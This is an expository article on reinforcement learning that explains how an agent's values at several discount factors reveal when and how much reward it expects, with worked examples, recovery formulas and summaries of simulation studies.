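# Reading when an agent expects reward from its values at many discount factors

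## What is a discounted value, and what is a bank of them?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act from a numerical signal called the reward. Most such programs learn to predict one number for each situation, its value, which is the total reward to expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A large reward far off and a small one close by can produce the same value, so one cannot tell from the value alone when the reward should arrive. Some programs learn the value of the same situation at many discount factors at once, and from these values one can in principle work out how much reward to expect at each future step.

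### Rewards, returns and values

The learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent is in some state (such as a robot's position in a maze), takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. The standard theory assumes that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, so the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

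The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by a weight that shrinks with its delay. Let r_t be the reward t steps from now, so that r_0 is the reward for the step the agent is about to take, and let γ (gamma) be the discount factor. Then

return = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 to the return. Many textbooks number the first reward 1 instead of 0, but they also give it full weight, so the values are the same.

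Chance usually plays a part in both the environment and the policy, so the return differs from one run to the next. The value is its average:

V(γ) = E[Σ γ^t r_t],

where E stands for the expected, or average, outcome and the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The value also depends on the state from which the agent starts and on the policy that it follows. Where the state matters, the notation is V(s, γ).

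This is a state value. An action value, written Q in the literature, is slightly narrower. It is the average return if the agent takes one particular action now and follows its policy afterwards. The state value is the average of the state's action values, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each action. Agents that choose by comparing actions need action values, because a state value does not show which action is responsible for it. The arithmetic of discounting is the same for both.

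### Why discount, and how far ahead

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) lists two common reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, and it pushes the agent to reach its goal sooner. If the discount factor is too low, the agent becomes short-sighted. Setting γ = 1 can make learning unstable because the sum may be unbounded.

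γ can also be read as the probability that the agent's run continues at each step. Suppose the agent does not discount, but its run has a 1 − γ chance of ending for good at every step. A reward t steps away then reaches the agent with probability γ^t, which is the weight discounting would give it. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, proved that the two descriptions give the same value for every policy, state and action. An agent with a single γ therefore behaves as if it faced a known, constant risk of its run ending.

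The same reading supplies a measure of how far into the future a value reaches. If a run continues with probability γ at each step, it lasts 1 + γ + γ² + … steps on average, and this series adds up to

τ = 1/(1 − γ).

*Gamma-Nets* (Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the effective horizon for different discount factors, including 2 steps for 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. The relation is far from linear, since raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 8 steps, while the much smaller increase from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90.

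Rewards beyond the horizon still count toward the value. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and all later steps carry the other 35%. A large enough reward well past the horizon can still make up most of the value.

What an agent ought to do can depend on the horizon. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fork with two branches. The left branch pays 10 at once. The right branch pays nothing at first, then 50, then −50, so its value is 50γ − 50γ². Nothing in this little world is random, and one can work out the values by hand:

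| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Value of left branch | Value of right branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.5 |

At γ = 0.5, the right branch is better because the gain counts for 25 and the loss one step later for 12.5, leaving 12.5 compared with 10 on the left. At 0.9 and 0.99, the left branch is better because the loss cancels 90% and 99% of the gain. The left branch is also better below about 0.28, where the gain of 50 is itself heavily discounted.

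The best horizon also varies between tasks in less artificial settings. Samiei, Precup and Masset had agents collect 40 rewards from two clusters on a grid, and tried ten discount factors. Nine had horizons that roughly doubled from 2 steps to 512, and the tenth applied no discounting. The best horizon was about 16 steps when the clusters were tight and about 32 when the rewards lay further apart.

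### Temporal-difference learning

An agent observes rewards but not values, so it has to estimate values from experience. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops the basic learning methods from this fact. The most obvious method is to wait until a run has finished, add up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and average over many runs. This works, but it is slow when runs are long and cannot be used when they never end.

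Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton formalised in 1988, avoids the wait. It relies on a property of the discounted sum. Every term after the first contains at least one factor of γ. Take that factor out, and what remains is simply the return from the next state. Hence, with s′ for the next state,

V(s, γ) = E[r_0 + γ V(s′, γ)].

The value of a state equals the reward for the coming step plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. Estimates that have not yet settled will violate this equation, and the size of the violation after a single step is the TD error:

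δ = r_0 + γ V(s′, γ) − V(s, γ).

The agent then moves its estimate for the state it has just left by a small fraction of δ.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent's current estimate for a state is 4. It acts, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state whose estimate is 5. Based on this step, the first state's value would be 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the TD error is 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.15, to 4.15. The agent can make this correction after a single step, without knowing how the environment works.

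The target of 5.5 contains an estimate, which may be wrong. The agent's estimates are still guaranteed to converge to the true values if the policy stays fixed and the agent keeps a separate entry for each state, keeps visiting every state, and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. For neural networks, which share parameters between states, this guarantee does not hold in general.

So far the policy has been given, and the task has been to find out how much reward it brings, which is called policy evaluation. To learn the best policy, the agent must also improve its behaviour while its estimates are still changing. Q-learning, the best-known method for this, updates action values with a TD error that uses the highest action value in the next state, whatever action the agent takes there. Its estimates approach the values of the best policy for the chosen γ.

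The words "for the chosen γ" matter with several discount factors. Evaluating one policy at γ = 0.5 and at γ = 0.9 gives two summaries of the same stream of future rewards, but running Q-learning at 0.5 and at 0.9 may give the values of two different policies, one that turns right at the fork above and one that turns left.

### Predicting signals other than reward

In the TD error, r can be any number the agent can read at each step, not just a reward, and the same update will learn its expected discounted sum. Such a signal is called a cumulant, and the prediction is called a general value function. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives as examples of cumulants whether a loud bang has just occurred and whether a tree is visible in the camera image.

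A policy, a cumulant and a discount factor define a general value function. Together they specify a question about the future. Sherstan and colleagues give examples for a small mobile robot, such as how much current its motors will use over the next three seconds if it spins clockwise. Here the policy is to spin clockwise, the cumulant is the motor current, and the discount factor sets the three seconds, which is an effective horizon rather than a strict cutoff.

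A useful cumulant equals 1 whenever the agent is in one chosen state and 0 otherwise. Its discounted sum is the expected number of future visits to that state, with later visits counting for less. Computing this for every pair of states gives the successor representation, which *Predictive representations* (2024) lists in the same table as ordinary action values. The TD updates in that table have the same form and differ in the quantity being summed. Mathematical results about recovering the timing of rewards from discounted values therefore also apply to the timing of other events.

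### Values at many discount factors

A bank of values is a set of values for the same state, policy and reward (or other cumulant), each with its own discount factor. The right-hand column of the table above is a small example. Its values (12.5, 4.5 and 0.5) are all computed from the same three rewards (0, 50 and −50).

Learning a bank takes more computation and memory than learning one value, but no more experience. At each step, the reward and the next state are the same for every discount factor, and only γ and the current estimates differ. Suppose the agent in the numerical example above also keeps estimates at γ = 0.5, which are 1.5 for the first state and 2 for the next. The same reward of 1 gives a target of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and a TD error of 0.5, so with the same step size the first state's estimate moves to 1.55.

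With few states, the agent can keep one table for each discount factor, as Samiei, Precup and Masset did. With a neural network, there are two main designs. The first uses separate heads, which are outputs of the network each trained for one prediction, here the value at one discount factor. In the agents that Fedus and colleagues trained on Atari video games, most of the network turned the screen into a list of features, and each head combined these features using its own weights to produce its action values. Adding a head takes little computation because all the heads share most of the network. But the designer has to choose the discount factors in advance, and the network has no output for any other.

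The alternative is a discount-conditioned network, a single network that takes γ as an input alongside the state. Sherstan and colleagues trained theirs on several discount factors at every step, changing most of them during training. Such a network can estimate the value at any γ, including one never used in training, though the estimate may not be reliable. In effect, it gives a curve of value against γ rather than the list of numbers from the first design.

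Knowing when an agent expects reward helps explain why it acts as it does. Suppose an agent passes up a reward within reach. It may be on its way to a larger one twenty steps later, or it may have misjudged the situation, and a high value alone is consistent with both. If an observer knew that the agent expected a large reward in about twenty steps, the choice would make sense, and the observer could wait to see whether the reward came. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, argue that agents which work with people need to be able to explain their decisions, and that a single predicted sum is a poor basis for this because it leaves out which rewards the agent expects and when. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits action values over time to show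 when a policy collects its rewards. Both approaches train an agent to predict the separate rewards. If an agent already has a bank of values, an observer could use that instead, provided that the timing can be extracted from it.

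## What does one value hide, and what do two or three reveal?

Suppose an agent will receive exactly one reward, and the value of its current state is 0.59 at a discount factor of 0.9. The reward could be 1 and arrive after 5 steps, since 0.9⁵ = 0.59. It could also be 2.87 and arrive after 15 steps. For any delay, some reward size produces the same value, so we can't tell from this value alone which combination is correct.

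Knowing the same state's value at a second discount factor removes the ambiguity. The rewards in the table below are all worth 0.59 at γ = 0.9, but their values at γ = 0.99 are far apart.

| Size of reward | Delay (steps) | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | First value divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 2.87 | 15 | 0.59 | 2.47 | 0.24 |
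| 13.93 | 30 | 0.59 | 10.30 | 0.06 |

A delay of 15 steps removes 79% of a reward at γ = 0.9 but only 14% at γ = 0.99, so the ratio of the second value to the first grows with the delay. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, a paper on artificial agents and dopamine neurons in mice, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) point out that the pattern of values across discount factors does not depend on the reward's size. If the reward doubles, both values double and their ratio stays the same.

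### Calculating the delay

For a single reward of size R after t steps, the values at two discount factors γ1 and γ2 are

V1 = R γ1^t and V2 = R γ2^t.

Dividing one by the other cancels the size:

V1/V2 = (γ1/γ2)^t.

Taking logarithms brings t down from the exponent, which gives

t = ln(V1/V2) / ln(γ1/γ2).

The size is then R = V1/γ1^t. For the values 0.59 and 2.47 in the table, ln(0.59/2.47) is −1.432 and ln(0.9/0.99) is −0.0953, so the delay is 15.02 steps and the size is 2.87. The extra 0.02 comes from rounding.

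Reinke (2018) proved this in *The Gamma-Ensemble*, though the delay there is one step larger because Reinke also counts the step on which the reward arrives. The theorem covers deterministic tasks in which the only reward comes on reaching a goal, and it requires both values to belong to the same path to a goal.

The effect of an error in the values depends on the pair of discount factors. With 0.9 and 0.99, an error of 5% in one value moves the calculated delay by about half a step. With 0.6 and 0.99, which are further apart, the same percentage moves it by only a tenth of a step. But values at 0.6 shrink so fast with delay that small absolute errors become large percentages. A reward of 1 after 15 steps is worth 0.0005 at γ = 0.6, and an error of 0.001 in that value would change the calculated delay from 15 steps to 12.7. With 0.9 and 0.99, the same error in the value at 0.9 would change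 it by 0.05 steps. Low discount factors are therefore useful mainly for timing rewards that are close.

The requirement that both values belong to the same path is easy to violate. Reinke's agent consists of several modules that each run Q-learning with their own discount factor, so different modules may learn paths to different goals. In a task with a reward of 1 five steps away and a reward of 2.5 fifteen steps away, the near goal has the higher value at γ = 0.9 (0.59 against 0.51), but the far goal has the higher value at γ = 0.99 (2.15 against 0.95). Putting the two best values, 0.59 and 2.15, into the formula gives a reward of 2.46 after 13.6 steps, which matches neither goal.

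Two values alone can't reveal this mistake. The formula solves two equations for two unknowns, so some delay and size will always fit. A third discount factor provides a check, which Reinke uses to identify modules that share a goal. The method sorts the modules by discount factor and calculates a delay from each neighbouring pair. If three neighbours lead to the same goal, their two pairs give the same delay, whereas a pair that straddles a change of goal gives a different one. The check requires at least three modules with discount factors in the range that leads to a particular goal, and that range can be narrow.

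In Reinke's later *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each module also directly learns the expected total reward and the expected number of steps until the end of the run. It learns the number of steps with an undiscounted TD update, whose target is 1 plus the estimate for the next state. These predictions do not require a deterministic task, but the designer has to build them in from the start, whereas the formula works on values that an agent already has.

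### When there is more than one reward

A reward of 1 after 2 steps and another of 1 after 20 steps have a combined value of 0.93 at γ = 0.9 and 1.80 at γ = 0.99. From these two values, the formula gives a single reward of 1.93 after 6.9 steps. No reward arrives at that time, and the midpoint of the two delays is 11 steps.

The check with a third discount factor catches this error too. At γ = 0.6 the two rewards have a combined value of 0.36, and the pair 0.6 and 0.9 gives a delay of 2.3 steps instead of 6.9. A single reward would have given the same delay for both pairs. The 2.3-step delay mostly reflects the earlier reward, because the later one adds less than 0.0001 to the value at 0.6.

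A single reward that arrives at a random time can produce the same result. Suppose a reward of 2 arrives after 2 steps in half of all runs and after 20 steps in the other half. Because a value is an average over runs, this reward has the same values as the two rewards of 1, and the formula again gives 6.9.

Finding that the single-reward assumption has failed does not reveal which rewards the agent expects. Two rewards have two delays and two sizes, which makes four unknowns, so finding them generally takes at least four values. Fewer may be enough with other information, such as that all delays are whole numbers of steps. Longer sequences need more values, though in principle a large enough bank of values determines the whole sequence.

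### Four simulated tasks

Learned values are never exact, so Masset and colleagues tested how much timing information such values retain in practice. They simulated a track of 15 states, with a cue in the first state to mark the start and a reward somewhere along the track. In each episode, the agent learns values for a new version of the track from scratch, using TD learning with a separate table entry for each state. It learns them at three discount factors, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, whose effective horizons are 2.5, 10 and 100 steps.

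The three values of the first state then go into a decoder, a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units that answers a question about the track. A policy gradient method trains the decoder for 2,000 episodes, making answers more likely if they earned a reward. The decoder receives only a signal for whether its answer was right or wrong. Masset and colleagues chose this kind of training because an animal has no one to supply the correct answers.

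The simulation also included noise to prevent the decoder from succeeding by memorising values. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 after 2 steps is worth 0.81 and a reward of 4 after 15 steps is worth 0.82. A precise enough decoder could memorise that 0.81 means 2 steps and 0.82 means 15, and would then appear to read the delay from a single value. The noise came from drawing a new learning rate for each episode, 0.1 on average, and, in the first two tasks, from also varying the number of learning updates between 59 and 99.

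The comparison with single discount factors was fair. The decoder always had three inputs, and the single-discount agent filled them with three copies of the same discount factor. Masset and colleagues tried this with 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 and kept the best result for each task.

| Task | What the track contained | What the decoder had to report | Accuracy with three discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|
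| 1 | One reward of size 1 to 10, after 1 to 15 steps | The delay | 82% |
| 2 | One reward of size 1 to 4, after 1 to 8 steps | The value under hyperbolic discounting | 94% |
| 3 | One reward of size 1, with learning cut short | The delay | 92% |
| 4 | One reward of size 1 after 1 to 4 steps, plus small random rewards in every state | The value at γ = 0.9 without the random rewards | 93% |

These accuracies come from a version of the simulation in which the agent, whenever it updates a value, mixes in a 10% share of the average over all three values. Masset and colleagues consider some mixing likely in a brain, where neighbouring circuits may share activity, and they found that this amount preserves the advantages of separate values. With complete mixing, the values no longer differ between discount factors, so the delay can't be recovered from them.

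In all four tasks, using several discount factors worked better than using the best single one. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time in the first task. The decoder can't distinguish a small reward soon from a large one later using a single value, but it can most of the time with three.

The second task concerns hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward at delay t by 1/(1 + kt). This weight falls quickly at first and slowly later, and it describes the choices of people and animals better than γ^t does. Masset and colleagues set k to 0.9. A single ordinary value cannot be converted into a hyperbolic one. For example, at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 after 1 step and a reward of 2 after 8 steps have nearly the same value, 0.90 and 0.86, but their hyperbolic values are 0.53 and 0.24. An agent that can work out a reward's delay and size can apply whatever weighting it needs, including one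 it did not use during learning.

Masset and colleagues also placed two rewards on the track and tried to estimate the delay to each from the values. The estimates were more accurate with five discount factors than with three, as expected given the number of unknowns.

The decoder had a large advantage over an observer who meets an unfamiliar agent. It trained on thousands of tracks like those in the test, so it could learn that there was only one reward and that the delay was one of a few whole numbers. The standard mathematical inversion assumes neither, and Masset and colleagues note that it is very sensitive to noise and performs poorly in these tasks. The simulations are good evidence that values at three discount factors contain the delay of a single reward in usable form, but much weaker evidence that an observer could read the delays from an arbitrary agent without first training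 a decoder on known examples.

### Reading the delay before learning has finished

In the third task, the agent has not had time to learn the correct values, so a low value may mean that the reward is far away or that the agent has not met it often enough. These two explanations are hard to tell apart with one discount factor, but values at several discount factors show the delay to the reward long before the values themselves are correct.

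A chain of three states, A, B and C, shows why. The agent always moves from A to B to C and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C, so the reward is two steps away from A. All estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first run, only the estimate for C changes, to 0.1. On the second run, the estimate for B moves a tenth of the way towards γ × 0.1, which makes it 0.01γ. On the third run, the estimate for A moves a tenth of the way towards γ × 0.01γ, which makes it 0.001γ².

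The correct value of A is γ². After three runs, the estimate is a thousandth of that at every discount factor. The reward's effect passes through two states to reach A and is multiplied by γ for each, however small the updates are. After any number of runs, the estimate is γ² times a multiplier that depends on the learning rate and the number of runs but not on γ. (After N runs, the multiplier is the probability of at least three successes in N independent attempts that each succeed 10% of the time.) Dividing the estimate at one discount factor by the estimate at another therefore cancels the multiplier.

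| Runs so far | Common factor | Estimate at γ = 0.9 | Estimate at γ = 0.99 | Calculated delay | Calculated size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 2 | 1.00 |

The formula gives the correct delay as soon as the estimates are above zero, but not the correct size, because it can't separate the size of the reward from the fraction of its value that the agent has learned. An agent that has learned a third of the value of a reward of 1 has the same estimates as one that has fully learned a reward of 1/3.

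In a related experiment by Masset and colleagues, an agent chooses between two branches, each 5 to 15 steps long, after travelling each one between 1 and 99 times. The decoder has to report which branch is shorter. Suppose a reward of 1 lies 5 steps away on one branch and 10 steps away on the other, and the agent has taken the short branch 20 times and the long one 99 times. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, its estimates would be 0.007 for the short branch and 0.14 for the long one. The long branch looks about twenty times better at that single discount factor, but the ratio between each branch's estimates at 0.9 and 0.99 still gives the correct distances of 5 and 10 steps.

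The cancellation also means the noise in the first task should do little harm. As long as all three values share the learning rate drawn for the episode, a different rate or number of updates multiplies them by the same factor. The decoder's errors in that task probably come from its limited training and from the 10% mixing, which does change the ratios.

Masset and colleagues proved a more general version for tracks with several rewards. At any time during learning, the estimate is a sum of one term per reward, and each term is γ^t times a factor that does not depend on γ. Inverting the values therefore gives non-zero amounts at exactly the steps where rewards occur. The proof relies on several conditions, and the small chain above shows what happens without them.

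The learning rate has to be the same for every discount factor. If it is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 but 0.05 at γ = 0.99, the estimates for A after 20 runs are 0.26 and 0.07, and the formula gives a delay of −13 steps. After 100 runs, it gives 0.7 steps. The error disappears only when both values have converged.

The estimates also have to start at zero, or one has to correct for their starting value. If every estimate in the chain starts at 1, part of that 1 remains after 20 runs and looks like extra reward close by, so the calculated delay is 1.5 steps instead of 2. This is a problem for neural networks because their initial outputs are arbitrary. Their estimates for different states also share parameters, so an update for one state changes the others in ways that the proof does not cover.

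Rewards must always come at the same steps, although their sizes may vary. If the delay varies from run to run, the half-learned estimates reflect whichever delays have occurred so far. The proof also assumes that all rewards are positive. If a step sometimes brings a gain and sometimes a loss, the two can cancel in the estimate, making it look as if nothing ever happens at that step.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds if there are several rewards. The factors differ between steps because the values take more runs to reflect a distant reward. In the earlier example, with rewards of 1 after 2 and 20 steps, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a factor after 50 runs of 0.89 for the near reward and about four billionths for the far one. The far reward's factor is not zero, so the theorem holds, but no realistic decoder could detect it. At this point the two-value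 formula gives a delay of 2, as if the far reward did not exist, and its answer moves towards 6.9 as learning continues.

### The myopic learning bias

In the fourth task, learning is incomplete in a different way. The agent travels the track only once, and every state gives a small random reward in addition to the reward of 1 somewhere ahead. The decoder has to estimate what the value at γ = 0.9 would be if the agent had made the trip enough times for the random rewards to average out.

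The most informative discount factor here depends on the delay before the reward of 1. If that reward is close, a value at a low discount factor consists mostly of it, while a value at a high one also includes the later random rewards. If the reward is far away, it adds little to a value at a low discount factor. An agent with several values can first estimate the delay from their pattern and then rely on the value that is most informative for that delay.

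Masset and colleagues call the underlying effect the myopic learning bias. When experience is limited, the best discount factor depends on where the uncertainty lies. A low discount factor gives more accurate values when the agent is more certain about the near future than the distant future, and a high one does in the opposite case. This holds whether the uncertainty comes from random rewards or from paths the agent has not yet explored.

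A maze with two forks demonstrates the effect. Most states give a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5, and two states always give 1. The reliable reward that should determine the choice is some distance from the first fork and close to the second. The agent learns from only three trips, which together cover the available branches once, and then must choose a branch at each fork.

Rough arithmetic shows why neither discount factor is good at both forks. Suppose ten states lie ahead, each with a random reward from that range, and one of them pays an additional 1. At γ = 0.6, the random rewards add up to a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.36. The additional reward contributes 0.6 if it is one step away, which is well above that error, but only 0.05 if it is six steps away. At γ = 0.99, the typical error is 0.87, and the additional reward contributes 0.99 at one step and 0.94 at six.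 Compared with γ = 0.6, this makes the reward harder to detect when it is near but much easier when it is distant.

In the maze, the agent with discount factors of 0.6 and 0.99 chose correctly 94% of the time, compared with 77% for an agent with two copies of 0.6 and 83% for one with two copies of 0.99. The standard errors are 1 to 2 percentage points, so the differences are well beyond chance. As in the track tasks, a decoder learned how to combine the two values by training on many versions of the same maze with the branch positions shuffled.

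The bias also appears in less contrived settings. In one, an agent moves at random over a grid with two kinds of special area, one with a reward of −4 and one with a reward of 2. For every pair of states, Masset and colleagues checked whether the agent's estimates ranked them in the same order as the true values at γ = 0.99. After two trips that started near the special areas, estimates at low discount factors ranked the states better than estimates at 0.99 did, even though the true values used 0.99. When the trips started far away, higher discount factors gave better rankings. The advantage of low discount factors faded as the agent made more trips.

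They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the agent must land a spacecraft. A neural network chose actions by its values at γ = 0.99 and also learned values at 25 other discount factors, from 0.6 to 0.99. The values at lower discount factors ranked states more accurately close to the landing site, while those at higher discount factors were more accurate far from it.

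An agent must know which part of the future is uncertain to benefit from the bias, and its values do not always contain this information. In the fourth task the delay is enough, because the one reliable reward is also the one that stands out. When the uncertainty comes from unexplored paths, Masset and colleagues suggest that the agent may need a separate estimate, such as a count of the paths it has not yet tried at each distance.

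## How do values at many discounts encode a whole sequence of rewards?

Two values are enough to find the delay and size of a single reward. To see how this extends to a whole sequence, treat the discount factor as a variable. In the definition of the value, chance affects the rewards but not the weights γ^t, so the weights can move outside the average:

V(γ) = E[r_0] + E[r_1] γ + E[r_2] γ² + E[r_3] γ³ + …

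Such a sum is a power series, and the numbers that multiply the powers of γ are its coefficients. Here the coefficients are the expected rewards, in order. For example, the right branch of the fork has the value 50γ − 50γ², and its coefficients are the rewards 0, 50 and −50.

An observer usually has values and not a formula, but the values determine the coefficients. At γ = 0, every term but the first disappears and V equals E[r_0]. The slope of V at γ = 0 is E[r_1]. In general, differentiating V t times, setting γ to 0 and dividing by t! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to t) gives E[r_t]. Two different expected reward sequences therefore can't have the same value at every discount factor. If the rewards are bounded, the values at discount factors between 0.90 and 0.91 alone would determine the whole sequence, although very different sequences may have nearly equal values there.

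All of this assumes that the values belong to one policy.

### The z-transform and the Laplace transform

Engineers use the same kind of series to analyse signals sampled at regular intervals. They multiply the sample at each step t by z^(−t) and add up the results. The sum, as a function of z, is the signal's z-transform. Masset and colleagues note that the values across discount factors are the z-transform of the expected rewards, with z = 1/γ.

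In continuous time, the sum becomes an integral. Since γ^t equals e^(t ln γ), writing s for −ln γ gives

V = ∫ e^(−st) r(t) dt,

where r(t) is the expected reward per unit of time at delay t and the integral runs from now into the indefinite future. This is the Laplace transform of r. The number s is the rate at which the weight on future rewards decays. It is 0.105 per step for γ = 0.9 and 0.010 for γ = 0.99, and its inverse, 9.5 or 99.5 steps, is close to the effective horizon of 10 or 100.

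Both transforms have an inverse, but the usual textbook formulas for it use complex values of z or s, and a bank of values contains only real discount factors between 0 and 1. Emil Post published a formula in 1930 that needs only real ones. To estimate the expected reward at delay t, choose a whole number k, set s = k/t and differentiate V k times with respect to s:

r(t) ≈ (−1)^k × s^(k+1) / k! × (k-th derivative of V at s).

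The result is a blurred version of r that gets sharper as k grows. With k = 100, the blur has a standard deviation of about 10% of the delay, which is 1 step for a reward 10 steps away and 10 steps for a reward 100 steps away.

### Exact recovery from a finite bank

A real bank has a limited number of values, and each gives one equation for the expected rewards. Suppose an observer has exact values at three discount factors and knows that all rewards on the right branch of the fork come at steps 0, 1 and 2. The table shows how much each step's reward counts towards each value.

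| Discount factor | Weight of step 0 | Weight of step 1 | Weight of step 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.495 |

In matrix form, the three equations are

V = L r,

where V is the column of values, r is the column of expected rewards and L is the block of nine weights. The entry of L for discount factor γ and step t is γ^t.

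Subtracting each row from the one below removes r_0, the reward at step 0. Dividing each difference by the gap between its two discount factors leaves r_1 + 1.4 r_2 = −20 and r_1 + 1.89 r_2 = −44.5. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.49 r_2 = −24.5, so r_2 is −50. Substituting back gives r_1 = 50 and r_0 = 0, which are the correct rewards.

The values at any n different discount factors determine a sequence of n rewards. Suppose two sequences of n rewards had the same values at all n discount factors. The difference between their values would be a polynomial in γ of degree at most n − 1, and it would equal zero at n points. Such a polynomial has at most n − 1 zeros unless all its coefficients are zero, so the two sequences must be identical.

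L depends only on the discount factors, so an observer can compute its inverse once and use it for every state and every task.

Exact recovery also requires that no reward comes after the n steps. In the earlier example, the agent expects a reward of 1 after 2 steps and another of 1 after 20 steps. If the observer uses the same three discount factors and assumes that all rewards come by step 2, solving the equations gives rewards of 6.7, −20.9 and 16.2 at steps 0, 1 and 2. These fit all three values exactly, but the real rewards at those steps are 0, 0 and 1.

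If rewards may continue indefinitely, their values at a finite set of discount factors don't determine them. For example, rewards of 0.891, −1.89 and 1 at three successive steps have a value of zero at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, so adding them to any sequence leaves both values unchanged. Every finite set of discount factors has such sequences, though larger sets need longer ones. In practice, an observer wants to recover rewards at more steps than there are values, and the values are noisy. Recovering the rewards therefore requires extra assumptions and regularisation, which limits how much small errors in the values distort the result.

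### From memory to prediction

The idea of storing times in this way came from research on human memory. In older models, the trace of each event fades at a single exponential rate. *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations* (2022) explains that the strength of a memory is then a poor guide to its age, since a weak memory may be old or may be of an event the person paid little attention to. Similarly, a single discounted value may be low because the reward is far off or because it is small.

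The network in Shankar and Howard's *Optimally fuzzy temporal memory* (2012) has a first layer of leaky integrators, units that respond to an event and then decay, each at its own rate s. At time t after a brief event, each unit's activity is proportional to e^(−st), so the layer contains the Laplace transform of the past. A second layer applies Post's formula to reconstruct what happened when. The reconstruction is less precise for older events. Shankar and Howard consider this a good use of limited memory, because the exact time of an event matters less if it happened 100 seconds ago than if it happened 10 seconds ago.

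In *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time*, Tiganj, Gershman and colleagues (2018) used this memory to predict the future. Their model associates each stimulus with the memory of what came before it. When a familiar stimulus appears again, the associations provide a timeline of what usually follows. One of their examples is a cup of very hot coffee, which would burn the drinker's mouth now but be pleasant in a few minutes. A single value would merge these two outcomes, which the timeline keeps separate. They also note that the decaying units already contain all the information in the timeline, and that the timeline just makes this information easier to use.

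That model learns by association and does not use TD learning. Tano, Dayan and Pouget (2020) showed in *A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary TD learning leads to the same transform. If separate units each learn a value with their own discount factor, their values converge to the transform of the expected future rewards. A reward of 1 that is t steps in the future has a value of e^(−st), which is also the level of a leaky integrator t steps after an event. The integrator's memory of the event fades by itself, whereas an agent must learn from experience which rewards to expect.

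Tano and colleagues also point out that if a task's deadline moves forward, an agent that has recovered the expected rewards can add up only those that come before the new deadline, without relearning the values.

### The mean delay and its spread

Some questions about timing don't require the whole sequence. If γ rises by 1%, a reward t steps away counts for about t% more. The percentage by which the whole value rises therefore shows how far away the rewards are on average. In exact terms, if no expected reward is negative and at least one is positive,

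slope of ln V against ln γ = Σ t γ^t E[r_t] / Σ γ^t E[r_t].

The mean delay to reward weights each step by its discounted reward. With rewards of 1 after 2 and 20 steps, the near reward makes up 87% of the value at γ = 0.9 and the far one 13%, so the mean delay is 4.3 steps. At γ = 0.99, the shares are 55% and 45%, and the mean delay is 10.2 steps.

The two-value formula for the delay of a single reward gave 6.9 steps for this pair of rewards. That formula gives the average slope between the two discount factors, so its answer lies between 4.3 and 10.2. For a single reward of size R, ln V equals ln R + t ln γ, which is a straight line in ln γ with slope t. A slope that changes with γ is a sign of more than one possible delay.

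The second derivative of ln V with respect to ln γ equals the variance of the delay under the same weights. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how spread out the rewards are in time.

| Expected rewards | Mean delay at γ = 0.9 | Standard deviation at γ = 0.9 | Mean delay at γ = 0.99 | Standard deviation at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 after 10 steps | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 after 2 steps and 1 after 20 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
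| 1 at every step | 9 | 9.5 | 99 | 99.5 |

At γ = 0.99, the single reward and the pair have almost the same mean delay, and only the spread distinguishes them. With a reward of 1 at every step, the mean delay is always one step less than the effective horizon. A long mean delay at a high discount factor therefore need not mean that the agent expects anything unusual in the distant future.

An observer can estimate the slope from a bank by using the values at two neighbouring discount factors. For the pair of rewards, the exact values at 0.89 and 0.91 give a mean delay of 4.36 steps, compared with the true 4.35 at γ = 0.9. Estimating the variance takes at least three values. With a discount-conditioned network, the observer can differentiate the output with respect to γ if the network has learned the shape of the curve as well as its height.

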